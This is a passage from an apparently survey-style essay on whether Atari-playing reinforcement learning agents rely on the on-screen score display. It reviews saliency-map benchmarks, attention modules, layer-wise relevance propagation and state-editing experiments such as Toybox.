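For *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) trained DQNs on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods that make saliency maps by changing parts of the picture. One, Occlusion Sensitivity, slides a plain square across the screen and records the Q-value of the chosen action. Another, SARFA, identifies regions that matter specifically to the chosen action. The four methods other than SARFA regularly highlighted the score, but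 none of the SARFA maps they examined did.

They also measured how well each method finds the pixels that matter. They started with a fully covered screen, uncovered 84 pixels at a time from highest saliency to lowest, and tracked either the Q-value or the advantage of the action the agent had originally chosen. A good map should restore the output quickly and so get a high result. The averages over 1,000 states of each game, with black as the covering colour, were as follows.

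| Game | Q-value: Occlusion Sensitivity | Q-value: SARFA | Advantage: Occlusion Sensitivity | Advantage: SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Occlusion Sensitivity did better than SARFA on the Q-value in every game, and SARFA did better on the advantage. SARFA, which leaves out the score, is thus the method that best finds what matters to the choice of action. This agrees with the Enduro maps and extends the pattern to networks without separate value and advantage streams.

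The agreement is limited, because the results varied widely from state to state and the ranking of the methods depended on what covered the screen. When Huber and colleagues covered the screen with random noise instead of black, every method did poorly on the advantage, and in Frostbite and Space Invaders randomly generated maps beat them all. The observation about the score comes from looking at maps, without a count of how often it holds. Huber and colleagues explain it by calling the score a good indicator of the state's value, but they don't test whether the networks use it that way.

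### What a bright score display leaves open

None of these maps shows whether a higher number raises or lowers the value estimate. Wang and colleagues took absolute values, which removes the sign. Keeping the sign would not help much, because the gradient measures how the estimate changes as a pixel brightens, not as the number increases. Going from 7 to 8 lights up pixels, while going from 8 to 9 darkens some, so a positive gradient at one of those pixels doesn't mean that the estimate rises with the score.

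The score display could be bright in a saliency map under any of the three hypotheses, or through an accident of training. A dark display is also ambiguous, because the gradient can be near zero on one screen even if a different score would change the network's output considerably.

A saliency map can highlight the score display even when the digits don't affect the agent's behaviour. In an ordinary DQN, a map of one Q-value includes changes that all the actions share, which don't affect the choice between them. A map of the difference between the two highest Q-values would better show what determines the action, though it would still describe only the effects of small changes to the pixels.

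People also find it hard to infer behaviour from saliency. Iyer and colleagues asked 40 participants to predict Ms. Pac-Man's next move from either screenshots or object saliency maps. Those with maps were right 58.0 per cent of the time and those with screenshots 56.5 per cent, not a significant difference. In one case, most people with screenshots expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while most people with maps correctly expected it to continue down towards the pellets. In another, the group with screenshots did better.

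### Tests with randomised weights

A saliency map might also highlight the score simply because digits have sharp edges. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps of image classifiers for this kind of error. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal. In a second test, they compared the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a normally trained network.

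Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without any training. A method with that fault could highlight score digits in any network, trained or not. Wang et al. and Zahavy et al. used plain gradients, so this objection doesn't apply to their maps.

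Later work supports the result for plain gradients but questions the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. On specially built tasks with several objects in each picture, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. Passing is a minimum requirement, because it shows that the map depends on the learned weights but not that the brightest pixels are the ones the network relies on most.

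Huber and colleagues ran the randomised-weight test on their Atari DQNs. Most of the methods passed, including Occlusion Sensitivity, which, like object masking, compares a single Q-value before and after part of the screen is removed. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended only weakly on the output layer, which most directly determines the decision. Replacing the blur with black made little difference, but measuring the change in the chosen action alone, instead of in all the actions together, largely fixed the problem. The problem therefore comes from the policy formula. The value formula measures only one output, so it should not have this problem.

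Greydanus and colleagues had also tested their method on a case where they knew the answer. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, whose brightness showed the move that an expert agent would make, and trained networks to copy the expert. Control networks received random hints. After three million frames, both kinds played at or above human level in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps clearly differed between the two kinds in all three games. Like score digits, the hint pixels were small and stayed in a fixed place, so the method can evidently detect a network's reliance on symbols of this sort. But the hint pixels gave the right move outright, which a score display never does, and a weaker influence might be harder to detect.

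## Networks with built-in attention

Researchers make saliency maps by probing a trained network. Some networks instead contain an attention layer, which weights the regions of the picture before the network computes its output. Training adjusts this layer along with the rest of the network, and researchers can read the attention weights at each step to see which regions the network emphasised.

Suppose the convolutional layers divide the screen into 49 regions and describe each one by a list of numbers, its features. The attention layer computes a rating aᵢ for each region and converts the ratings into attention weights with the softmax function:

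pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a₄₉))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. If all the ratings are equal, every region has a weight of 0.020. If the region with the score display is rated 3 higher than the others, its weight is 0.295 and every other region's is 0.015. The network multiplies each region's features by that region's weight before passing them to the later layers, so it multiplies the score display's features by a number 20 times as large as the one it uses for any other region.

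An attention map shows the attention weights the network computed for the original frame, so making one doesn't require blurring or painting over parts of the screen. Unlike a saliency map, it doesn't measure how much changing the pixels would change the output.

### Region-Sensitive Rainbow

The closest look at attention in a value-based agent comes from Yang and colleagues, who added an attention module to Rainbow. Rainbow is a DQN with six improvements, including double DQN and the two streams of the dueling network. Its convolutional layers turn the 84×84×4 input into a 7×7 grid with 64 features at each place. The module rates each place twice, using only the 64 features found there, and so produces two attention patterns, P₁ and P₂. In Enduro it uses softmax. In Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders it uses a sigmoid function, which gives each region a weight between 0 and 1 independently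 of the others. The network then multiplies the grid of features I by each pattern and adds the results:

F = P₁ ⊙ I + P₂ ⊙ I

The value stream and the advantage stream both receive F, so attention to the score display can't show which stream uses the digits. *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) describes a Q-learning agent that could separate the two streams' attention, because it computes one set of attention weights for the state value and another for each action's advantage.

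Yang and colleagues trained their agent on eight games and compared it with their own run of Rainbow and with the published Rainbow scores. They trained both their agent and their own Rainbow for 50 million steps (100 million in Frostbite), while the published Rainbow was trained for 200 million.

| Game | Published Rainbow | Rainbow, their own run | Region-Sensitive Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,850.2 | 17,656.8 | 26,722.3 |
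| Breakout | 417.5 | 370.7 | 434.2 |
| Enduro | 2,125.9 | 2,283.6 | 2,329.1 |
| Frostbite | 9,590.5 | 11,298.3 | 12,902.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,380.4 | 6,686.3 | 7,219.3 |
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 15,898.9 | 73,601.4 | 245,307.3 |
| Space Invaders | 18,789.0 | 3,001.2 | 19,670.0 |

The largest gain, 555 per cent in Space Invaders, mostly reflects a poor run of plain Rainbow, since the gain over the published score is only 5 per cent. The gain in Enduro is 2 per cent. The averages cover three random seeds, but the paper describes these as seeds for the test games and doesn't mention training several networks per game.

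In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019), Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues put the same module into a PPO agent and trained five networks for each game. In Enduro, the networks averaged 3,851 points with the module and 3,808 without it, with a spread of about 1,670 in both cases. In Beam Rider, adding the module lowered the average from 6,949 to 583. Neither study provides much evidence that the module improves play in Enduro, so the scores can't show that attention to the meter of cars left to pass is useful.

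### The countdown in Enduro

Yang and colleagues show where a pattern falls by taking the region with the highest rating, computing the gradient of that rating with respect to the pixels, and blacking out every pixel where the gradient is zero. For most of the race, one pattern falls on the player's car and the other on the cars ahead. The second pattern moves from the cars to the meter when 13 cars are left to pass, and stays there at 12 and 11.

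Once the agent has met the day's target, it idles and receives no more reward until the next day. During this time, the attention pattern falls on the flags that show the target has been met. At dawn the agent prepares to race again, and the mountains and sky become important to its prediction of value. The pause in reward also supports the assumption in the earlier Enduro calculation that cars passed after the target don't count.

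The paper exists in several versions. According to Nikulin and colleagues, an early one left out Frostbite, and their account implies that it also left out Breakout. A later version with eight games contains the passage about the mountains and sky. The fullest version is labelled "Spring 2019" but dates from April 2023. It contains the countdown from 13 to 11 and adds a test on a game outside the Atari set.

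The shift at 13 cars agrees with the calculation, in which the meter has little effect on the value with 50 cars left but a large effect with 13. The calculation assumed one car every ten decisions, which is realistic. Yang and colleagues capped episodes at 27,000 decisions, so an average of 2,329 cars means at least one car every 11.6 decisions. At that rate, and ignoring the next day, the value with 13 cars left is 22 per cent below its level early in the day. But it is already 10 per cent lower with 20 cars left, and it declines smoothly, so the calculation does not explain why the shift comes at 13 in particular.

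One countdown is weak evidence that the network uses the meter in this way. A score of 2,329 corresponds to about eight completed days, so 200 test episodes would contain well over a thousand countdowns. Recording the meter reading when the pattern shifted in each one would show whether the shift regularly comes near the end. If it came at 13 on one day and at 150 on another, the agreement with the calculation would be a coincidence.

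A gap in the traffic close ahead could also produce the shift, without any change in how the network responds to the digits. The module rates each region from that region's features alone, so the highlight can move to the meter when the meter's rating rises or when the ratings of the regions with cars fall. The pictures also show only the region with the highest rating. If the cars had a weight of 0.21 and the meter 0.20, swapping the two would move the highlight to the meter but hardly change the input to the network's later layers.

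Each cell in the 7×7 grid depends on a patch of 36×36 input pixels, which is 18 per cent of the picture. On the console screen, that patch is about 69 pixels wide and 90 high, large enough to include much of the instrument panel and probably some of the road. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their maps can't pinpoint individual objects. A pattern on the meter may therefore also reflect the odometer or the day number.

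Taken at face value, the sequence fits the hypothesis that the network uses the score as a state feature better than it fits the others. The pattern moves to the meter when little reward remains, and to the flags when no reward is available until morning. The odometer would be a poor clock during the pause because it stops when the car stops, but the sky still shows the time.

The idling is also weak evidence that the display affects play, because an agent that couldn't tell whether it had met the target would have reason to keep racing. The flags show this directly, but in a game this predictable the agent might also be able to infer it from the light and the scenery.

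### Attention in actor-critic agents

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, gave an actor-critic agent a much narrower view of the screen. Its convolutional layers receive the full colour picture, 210 by 160 pixels, and produce a grid of 27×20 locations. Each location has a key, used to compute its attention weight, and a vector of values vᵢ, which holds the information the agent can retrieve. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory from step to step, sends out four queries. The better a query matches a location's key, the larger that location's weight pᵢ. Each query brings back one vector, the weighted sum over all 540 locations:

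answer = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p₅₄₀v₅₄₀

The policy and the value estimate depend on the current screen only through these four answers. The later layers of Region-Sensitive Rainbow instead receive the whole grid, with some regions weighted more heavily than others.

Mott and colleagues list the score among the usual targets of attention, along with the player, enemies and power-ups, and say it is important for calculating the value. They base the list on attention maps and videos from their trained agents and don't count how often the score appears. They report no experiment to support the remark about value. In a ten-frame sequence from Enduro, one of the four queries mostly follows the player's car and the score. It selects them mainly by appearance rather than position, although the score display never moves.

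They did test value in Ms. Pac-Man, using the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. They ran an agent for more than 200 ordinary frames and applied the blur to the last one. The value estimate of a baseline agent without attention depended mostly on the score. The attention agent's value estimate depended on paths further ahead in the maze, which matched the locations one of its queries emphasised. Both agents' policies depended mainly on the area around Ms. Pac-Man. As in the dueling network's Enduro maps, the score affected the baseline's value estimate more than its choice of action.

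This comparison doesn't establish that attention made the second agent rely less on the score, because the two agents differ in other ways. The attention agent has a memory and receives the previous reward as an extra input, so it could keep a tally of its rewards without reading the digits, while the baseline has only the screen. The memory may also have stored the score from earlier frames, in which case blurring the last frame would underestimate the agent's reliance on the score. Mott and colleagues trained another baseline with a memory and the previous reward, which would have made a fairer comparison, but they report no saliency maps for it.

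The attention agent also played Ms. Pac-Man better, reaching 443 per cent of the human level against 196 per cent for the baseline. The two value functions therefore describe different play. The published maps are examples from a single game, so they can't establish how common either pattern is.

Nikulin and colleagues designed an attention module and trained PPO agents with it on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The agents received the whole screen, shrunk to 84×84. The module converts each rating a into a weight ln(1 + eᵃ) and doesn't make the weights add up to 1, so a high weight on the score display need not lower the weights elsewhere. In the text, they don't mention any attention to the score in any of the six games. This is only weak evidence that the agents ignored it, because the researchers weren't looking for it and they print Enduro maps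 without describing what the maps highlight.

They do report attention to another display, the bar at the bottom of the screen in Seaquest that shows the submarine's remaining oxygen. As the oxygen runs low, one agent's attention concentrates around the bar, and the submarine rises to refill its air supply. Like the meter in Enduro, the bar stays in one place and matters most when it is nearly empty. But low oxygen requires a particular action, while a score display usually doesn't.

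Nikulin and colleagues also changed the score in Breakout, but to remove a limit on how many points agents could earn. No agent had exceeded 864, the total for both walls, so they replaced 864 with 432 in the emulator's memory, and the game's own code then produced a new wall. Breakout's program therefore uses the score to determine whether to replace a cleared wall. The change doesn't test whether the networks rely on the digits, since a fresh wall with 432 on the display is a normal screen. The ordinary PPO network's average score rose from 618 to 652, and no version gained more than 8 per cent.

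The original average of 618 is well above the 432 points available from one wall, so these agents often played the second wall despite the higher score on the display. Yang and colleagues quote an average of 612.5 for distributional DQN, which predicts the range of possible returns. Even if the score pixels hamper a DQN on the second wall, as Zahavy and colleagues suspected, they don't stop every Q-network from scoring there.

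### Attention weight and effect on the output

A region can have a large attention weight but little effect on the output. Suppose a Q-value is a sum of contributions pᵢcᵢ, where pᵢ is the attention weight of region i and cᵢ is what the region would add at full weight. If the cars have a weight of 0.5 and c = 0.1, they add 0.05. If the meter has a weight of 0.05 and c = 4, it adds 0.2. The attention map would be ten times brighter on the cars, but the meter would contribute four times as much. Region-Sensitive Rainbow can easily produce this mismatch because its later layers have separate learned weights for each region. The agent of Mott and colleagues adds all locations together before the later layers, which limits the mismatch but doesn't rule it out, because the value vectors can still differ in size.

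The region with the score can contribute a lot to the Q-value even if the output doesn't depend on the number displayed. If the region adds 0.2 at both 100 and 500 points, for example, the network emphasises it without using the digits. Conversely, the digits could affect the output by changing the attention weights elsewhere, for instance by shifting emphasis from distant cars to near ones. An attention map would show this shift without showing that the digits caused it.

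Yang and colleagues' gradient maps don't settle this either, because they show the gradient of a region's rating rather than of a Q-value. A bright pixel on the meter therefore means that changing the pixel would change how strongly the network emphasises that region, but the Q-value might rise, fall or stay the same.

Mott and colleagues offer some evidence that their attention maps are reliable. They set every attention weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero and rescaled the rest, and the agent played about as well as before in Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The regions with low weights are evidently not needed to play these games. But the test measured only the game score, and an actor-critic agent doesn't use its value estimate to choose moves. If the estimate had depended on score digits with a low attention weight, removing them could have made it much less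 accurate without changing the game score.

In the Ms. Pac-Man comparison, the attention maps matched the blurring results for both the value and the policy. This is better support, though it again comes from example frames. Mott and colleagues caution that the maps may not fully explain a decision.

Nikulin and colleagues judged their attention maps by another standard, the eye movements of people playing the same games. In Enduro, their main model's maps averaged 1.59 standard deviations above the mean at the places where people looked. On a stricter measure, of how well the maps distinguish those places from where people looked in other frames, the model scored 0.53, where chance is 0.5. Its attention was therefore in roughly the part of the screen where people looked, but it hardly followed their eyes from frame to frame. Even a closer match would not show what the network's output depended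 on.

Mott and colleagues came closer to a causal test in Seaquest. They added an extra enemy fish to the image without changing the game. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and then the agent turned and fired at it. The same technique would work for score digits. An experimenter could change the displayed score while holding the attention weights at their original values, then repeat the change with the weights free to respond. Any change in the value estimate under fixed weights would come from the digits' own features, and any further change would come from the shift in attention.

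## Attention to the score over the course of training

The maps discussed so far come mostly from fully trained networks and a few chosen frames. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) instead measured, at regular intervals during training, how much each object on the screen, including the score display, contributes to a network's output. They call this "attention", although their networks have no attention layer and the measure is saliency summed over each object.

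### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the network's output among the input pixels. It starts from the output, such as a Q-value, and works back one layer at a time. At each step, it splits the relevance Rⱼ of neuron j among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each one excited it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺] Rⱼ

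Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j, and the plus sign means that negative products count as zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevance adds up to the output. A black pixel has a value of 0 and would receive no relevance under this rule, so in the lowest layer the method splits relevance by the squared weights alone.

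Suppose a Q-value of 1.6 is the sum of three contributions from the last hidden layer: 1.5 from neuron A, 0.5 from neuron B and −0.4 from neuron C. LRP leaves out C and divides the 1.6 between A and B in proportion to their contributions, giving them relevances of 1.2 and 0.4. Beylier and colleagues keep the smallest set of neurons that accounts for 90 per cent of the relevance, which here means both A and B. They then apply LRP from each of these neurons down to the pixels and add up the relevance within each labelled object.

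| | Ball | Paddle | Bricks | Score display | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, relevance 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neuron B, relevance 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Share among the objects | 53% | 11% | 17% | 19% | – |

The average over 50 inputs gives the network's attention profile.

Neuron C shows a weakness of this method for studying the score. The state-feature hypothesis predicts that a Breakout network lowers its value estimate as the score rises. If a network does this, the digits may lower the estimate by exciting neurons like C, and LRP gives the digits no relevance for that effect. The profile can therefore underestimate the score's effect when the network uses the score sensibly.

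The shares are also relative, so the score's share can fall even when the digits contribute as much as before. In the example, it would fall from 19 to 9 per cent if the ball's total tripled and nothing else changed.

Large objects tend to receive large shares of the relevance because they have more pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) corrected for this by dividing an object's share of the relevance by its share of the screen area. A score display that covers 1.4 per cent of the screen and receives 2.8 per cent of the relevance would get a value of 2. Beylier and colleagues don't make this correction, so their profiles are better for comparing the same object at different times than for comparing the score with the much larger wall of bricks.

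Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to follow six DQNs as they learned Breakout. Relevance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle, and much later on the tunnel at the side of the wall. They didn't track the score, but they described a similar display in Video Pinball, where the player earns an extra ball by sending the ball through a pipe four times and icons at the bottom of the screen count the passes. In their example, a trained DQN's relevance maps highlighted the icons as the count rose. After the fourth pass, when the count was complete, the relevance moved to another part of the table. This is consistent with the network using the tally as a state feature, but the evidence comes from one network and a few frames.

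### Four algorithms in four games

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each algorithm on each of Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The algorithms were A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts the distribution of possible returns. All the agents had the same convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 512 units. The score was a labelled object in every game, and in Pong both players' scores were labelled.

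Every network was measured on a fixed set of inputs for each game, so changes in the profile could not come from changes in how the agent played. The inputs came from trained and untrained A2C agents, and each had to show all the labelled objects without overlap.

Early in training, before play noticeably improved, attention in Breakout shifted from the score and the bricks to the ball and the paddle under all four algorithms. The early changes were broadly similar in the other three games. Later the algorithms diverged. In Breakout, the bricks' share of attention rose again to about 60 per cent in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed around 20 per cent in A2C and PPO.

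It is less clear how much attention the score still receives at the end of training, because Beylier and colleagues plot its share over time but give no final figures. They also don't report that the value-based agents, DQN and QR-DQN, keep more attention on the score than the other agents do. In Breakout, the ball, paddle and score together receive only about 40 per cent of the attention in DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 80 per cent in A2C and PPO, and the bricks receive the rest. The attention profiles across all objects differed significantly between algorithms in every game, but that comparison doesn't isolate the score.

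There is reason to expect LRP to assign the score a larger share of relevance in the value-based agents. LRP starts from the output that determines the agent's policy. In a DQN this is a Q-value, which consists mostly of the state value because, as Lapuschkin and colleagues note, a trained network's Q-values usually differ little between actions. In an actor-critic agent, the policy output need not include the state value.

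Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, assumed this difference. When they compared the saliency maps of several algorithms with human eye movements, they cropped out the score because they expected DQN and similar agents to respond to it. They didn't measure how large that response was.

A network that responds strongly to the gaps in the wall already has most of the information in the score, which may partly explain why a value-based agent would not need the digits in Breakout. But the need for information doesn't fully explain the bricks' large share of attention, which also depended on the size of the replay memory. Beylier and colleagues trained DQN and QR-DQN with memories of between 100 and a million steps, using three agents for each size. Larger memories raised the bricks' share from about 25 to about 60 per cent.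 Beylier and colleagues suggest that training with a large memory reuses rare but informative events many times, which ties the network to particular patterns of bricks. The same could happen with particular scores, but they report this analysis only for the bricks.

The score's share of the saliency also depends on the saliency method. In a custom version of Pong, plain gradients, averaged gradients and blurring all gave the agent's score more weight than LRP did. They also put more than 60 per cent of their saliency on the background. Beylier and colleagues suggest that these methods produce less sharp maps, so saliency from the paddle may spill onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. If so, nearby objects could also account for some of the bright score displays in gradient maps of other games.

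An average over 50 inputs can also hide brief use of the digits, such as the late shift to the meter in Yang and colleagues' Enduro countdown. If a network used the score only near the end of a game and most of the inputs came from earlier, its average share would be small.

### Why the score stands out early

Beylier and colleagues built their custom Pong to control the rewards more closely than an Atari game allows. One version had the usual single ball. Another added a second ball that carried no reward. In the third, the agent also earned a point for returning the second ball and lost one for missing it. They tracked ten A2C agents on each version. In all three, the agents at first attended most to the displayed scores, later to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own paddle. Play improved at about the time the agent's own paddle became important.

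The early focus on the scores does not necessarily mean that the networks had learned to use them. Even with the random weights of an untrained network, bright objects produce most of the activity in the first layer, because black pixels are zeros and add nothing to its activations. LRP divides the output according to that activity. Pong's digits are bright against a dark background and much larger than the ball, so they would start with a large share of the output even if the network had never received a reward.

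Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they doubled the size of the ball but left the paddles unchanged, the ball received substantially more attention before any training. Guo and colleagues likewise found that untrained PPO networks already responded to visually prominent features. They compared the networks' saliency maps with those of a standard model of visual contrast, which uses only colour, brightness and the orientation of edges, and found that the two were more similar early in training than later. As training went on, the networks responded more to objects connected with reward.

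The early fall in the score's share is therefore weak evidence that the networks first relied on the digits and then stopped. Training may only have shifted the response from prominent objects to useful ones. Comparing each trained network with its untrained version would help, because a share above the initial level would mean that the score display had gained importance through training.

Prominence doesn't fully explain attention to the score, however. In Atari's Pong, A2C agents focused more on the opponent's score early in training than agents trained with the other three algorithms, although all four used the same kind of network. The opponent's score helps a critic predict reward when the agent loses nearly every rally, but PPO also trains a critic, so this doesn't explain why A2C agents focused on the score more than PPO agents did.

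The discount factor may affect how much attention to the score remains after training. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents with values of γ from 0.1 to 0.9999. In their Breakout example, the agent with γ = 0.9 responded mainly to the ball, and the agent with γ = 0.9999 mainly to the display at the top of the screen. A reward 50 steps away counts for 0.5 per cent of its size at γ = 0.9 and 99.5 per cent at γ = 0.9999, so information about the distant future is much more useful to the second agent. However, Guo and colleagues describe the display as the number of lives in their main text and as the score in an appendix. Breakout shows both in the same row, so the example doesn't establish which one mattered.

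### Recolouring the score display in Breakout

To find out whether the attention profiles were related to play, Beylier and colleagues changed colours in Breakout. In one test they recoloured the bricks. In the other they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks together, so that both tests altered a similar number of pixels. They repeated the tests after every million training steps, on all ten agents of each algorithm, and calculated

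Δr = (r_changed − r_normal) / r_normal,

where each r is the average reward over ten episodes. A value of −1 means that the agent no longer earned any reward, and 0 means that the change made no difference.

Recolouring the bricks left DQN and QR-DQN almost unable to play, with Δr approaching −1 during training. A2C and PPO played about as well as they did with the original colours. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms.

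The second result is evidence that the digits had little influence on the agents' moves. The networks received greyscale pictures, so recolouring an object changed only its brightness in their input. The brick test shows that such a change can ruin a DQN's play even when the bricks stay in the same places. If the DQNs had relied heavily on the digits to choose their moves, recolouring the display would probably have harmed their play too.

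But the test doesn't show how the networks would respond to a different number. Beylier and colleagues don't specify the new colours or whether the digits remained legible. If the digits were legible, the display still showed the correct score, and a network could have kept using it despite the new brightness. If they were illegible, the test was closer to masking.

The test also measured reward, not Q-values, so it could not have detected a change that shifted all of a DQN's Q-values equally, or one that affected only the critic in A2C and PPO. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the dueling network's saliency maps, in which the score appeared in the value stream.

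The score should also matter little for most of a Breakout game. The DQN agents levelled off at about 200 points and the other agents at about 400, while clearing the first wall brings the score to 432. Most of these games probably ended before the score became the only sign of whether another wall was coming, so the DQN result provides hardly any evidence for or against the earlier suspicion that score pixels hamper DQNs on the second wall.

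Variation between episodes could have hidden small effects. For example, if an agent averages 400 points with a standard deviation of 100 between episodes, the difference between two ten-episode averages has a standard error of about 45 points, or 11 per cent of the average. Averaging over ten agents reduces this to about 3.5 per cent, so a loss of a few per cent would still be hard to detect.

### The displayed score and the choice of ball

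An earlier study of custom Pong, *Revealing the learning process in reinforcement learning agents through attention-oriented metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), did find that the displayed scores affected play. The researchers trained 50 A2C agents on the version with two rewarding balls. An agent needed 41 points to win, while its opponent needed 21. These agents paid more attention to the scores than agents trained on the other two versions, so the researchers tested whether the scores affected which ball an agent chose to hit.

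The experiment used 100 situations in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same time, too far apart for the agent to hit both. It repeated each situation with every combination of displayed scores, from 0 to 40 for the agent and from 0 to 20 for the opponent, for a total of 861 combinations and 86,100 trials per agent. Unlike the recolouring test in Breakout, this experiment changed the displayed scores themselves while the paths of the balls stayed the same.

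The displayed scores influenced the choice of ball differently across agents. One group mostly hit the first ball, which both players compete for, until their own displayed score came close to 40, then tended to choose the second. This could be a sensible use of the score as a state feature. If points from the second ball count towards the 41 needed to win, as the higher target suggests, an agent with 40 points can win at once by returning that ball, while returning the first only keeps the rally going.

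Another group of agents changed their preference depending on whether the opponent's displayed score was above or below 10. A score normally gains a second digit at 10, which changes the picture far more than going from 7 to 8. The rules don't change at that point, and the opponent still needs about 10 more points to win, so these agents may have been responding to the extra bright pixels rather than to what the number meant.

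The agents responded in different ways, so a single explanation, such as the score acting as a reward signal, is less likely. If some agents use the number to judge how close they are to winning while others respond to the shape of the digits, an average over all 50 agents could hide both effects. The responses also show that digits can affect the moves of an actor-critic agent. The actor and critic share most of their layers, so features that help the critic may also affect the policy.

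The size of these effects is harder to judge because the researchers standardised each agent's preferences before grouping the agents. This put large and small changes on the same scale, so an agent whose preference for the first ball moved between 50 and 52 per cent could look much like one whose preference moved between 10 and 90 per cent. The researchers caution that the attention to the scores may be a side effect of the more complex game, in which the network has to respond to more of the screen.

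## Changing the displayed number during play

Many claims about how Atari agents use an object on the screen rest on a saliency map alone. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, counted how often researchers had tested such claims. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these made 46 claims. In all 46, the researchers interpreted the bright regions as where the agent focuses, and in 40 they also explained what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three of the 46 claims had further experimental evidence.

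None of those three concerned a score display. In Seaquest, researchers argued from generated screens that their agent did not understand the danger of low oxygen. They then ran it several times, and it mostly died of suffocation. In Ms. Pac-Man, another team placed an extra pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training, and the agent passed it by. The same team turned the alien formation upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the aliens. The survey lists no experiment for Zahavy and colleagues' claim that DQN bases its estimates on the score pixels, or for Yang and colleagues' account of the countdown in Enduro.

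Atrey and colleagues object that many of these explanations are unfalsifiable. For example, it is unclear what observation would disprove the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. They recommend stating, for each claim, the salient object, what the agent has learned about it, and the behaviour that results. An experimenter can then change the object and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

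### Editing the game state

Their own experiments use Toybox, a re-implementation of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. Researchers can pause a Toybox game at any point, export its state, edit it and resume play from the edited version (Tosch, Clary et al., *Toybox*, 2019). The state holds everything that can change between frames, including the score.

A saliency method changes the picture after the game has drawn it. Blurring a score of 57 leaves a grey smudge that the game could never display. If a researcher instead changes the stored score from 57 to 140, the game draws a sharp 140 in the usual place.

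Atrey and colleagues call a change to the pixels alone a distortion, and a change to the game state that also alters something else that matters a "fat-hand" intervention. Overwriting the score in Amidar largely avoids both problems because it leaves the maze, the player and the enemies where they were. But it can still combine familiar elements into a screen that never occurs in play, such as a score of 0 on a half-finished maze.

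They also used Toybox to test the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. In one frame, the tunnel through the bricks was bright on the saliency map. When they shifted the whole wall sideways without changing the tunnel's shape, the tunnel's saliency fell as it moved left and rose as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. Saliency depended on the tunnel's position, so the original map was poor evidence that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels wherever they appear.

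Toybox is not an exact copy of the Atari games, whose source code is not available. An earlier workshop paper, *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018), describes its pictures as nearly indistinguishable from the originals. To compare play, Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three actor-critic algorithms on both versions of every game. Scores and rankings were similar in Breakout and Amidar. They were not comparable in Space Invaders because Toybox has only the first level of that game. The comparison included no Q-networks.

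### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues trained an A2C agent on the game for 40 million iterations, with γ = 0.99 and the same convolutional design as the 2015 DQN. On the agent's saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure throughout the episode.

They considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with higher reward, which is close to the hypothesis that the score acts as a reward signal. Or it might have built a kind of lookup table that links each score to an action, using the score to guide its route through the maze. They tested the second explanation.

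A lookup table could work because Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its moves always reaches a given score in the same situation. The score would then indicate the agent's progress along its route rather than elapsed time.

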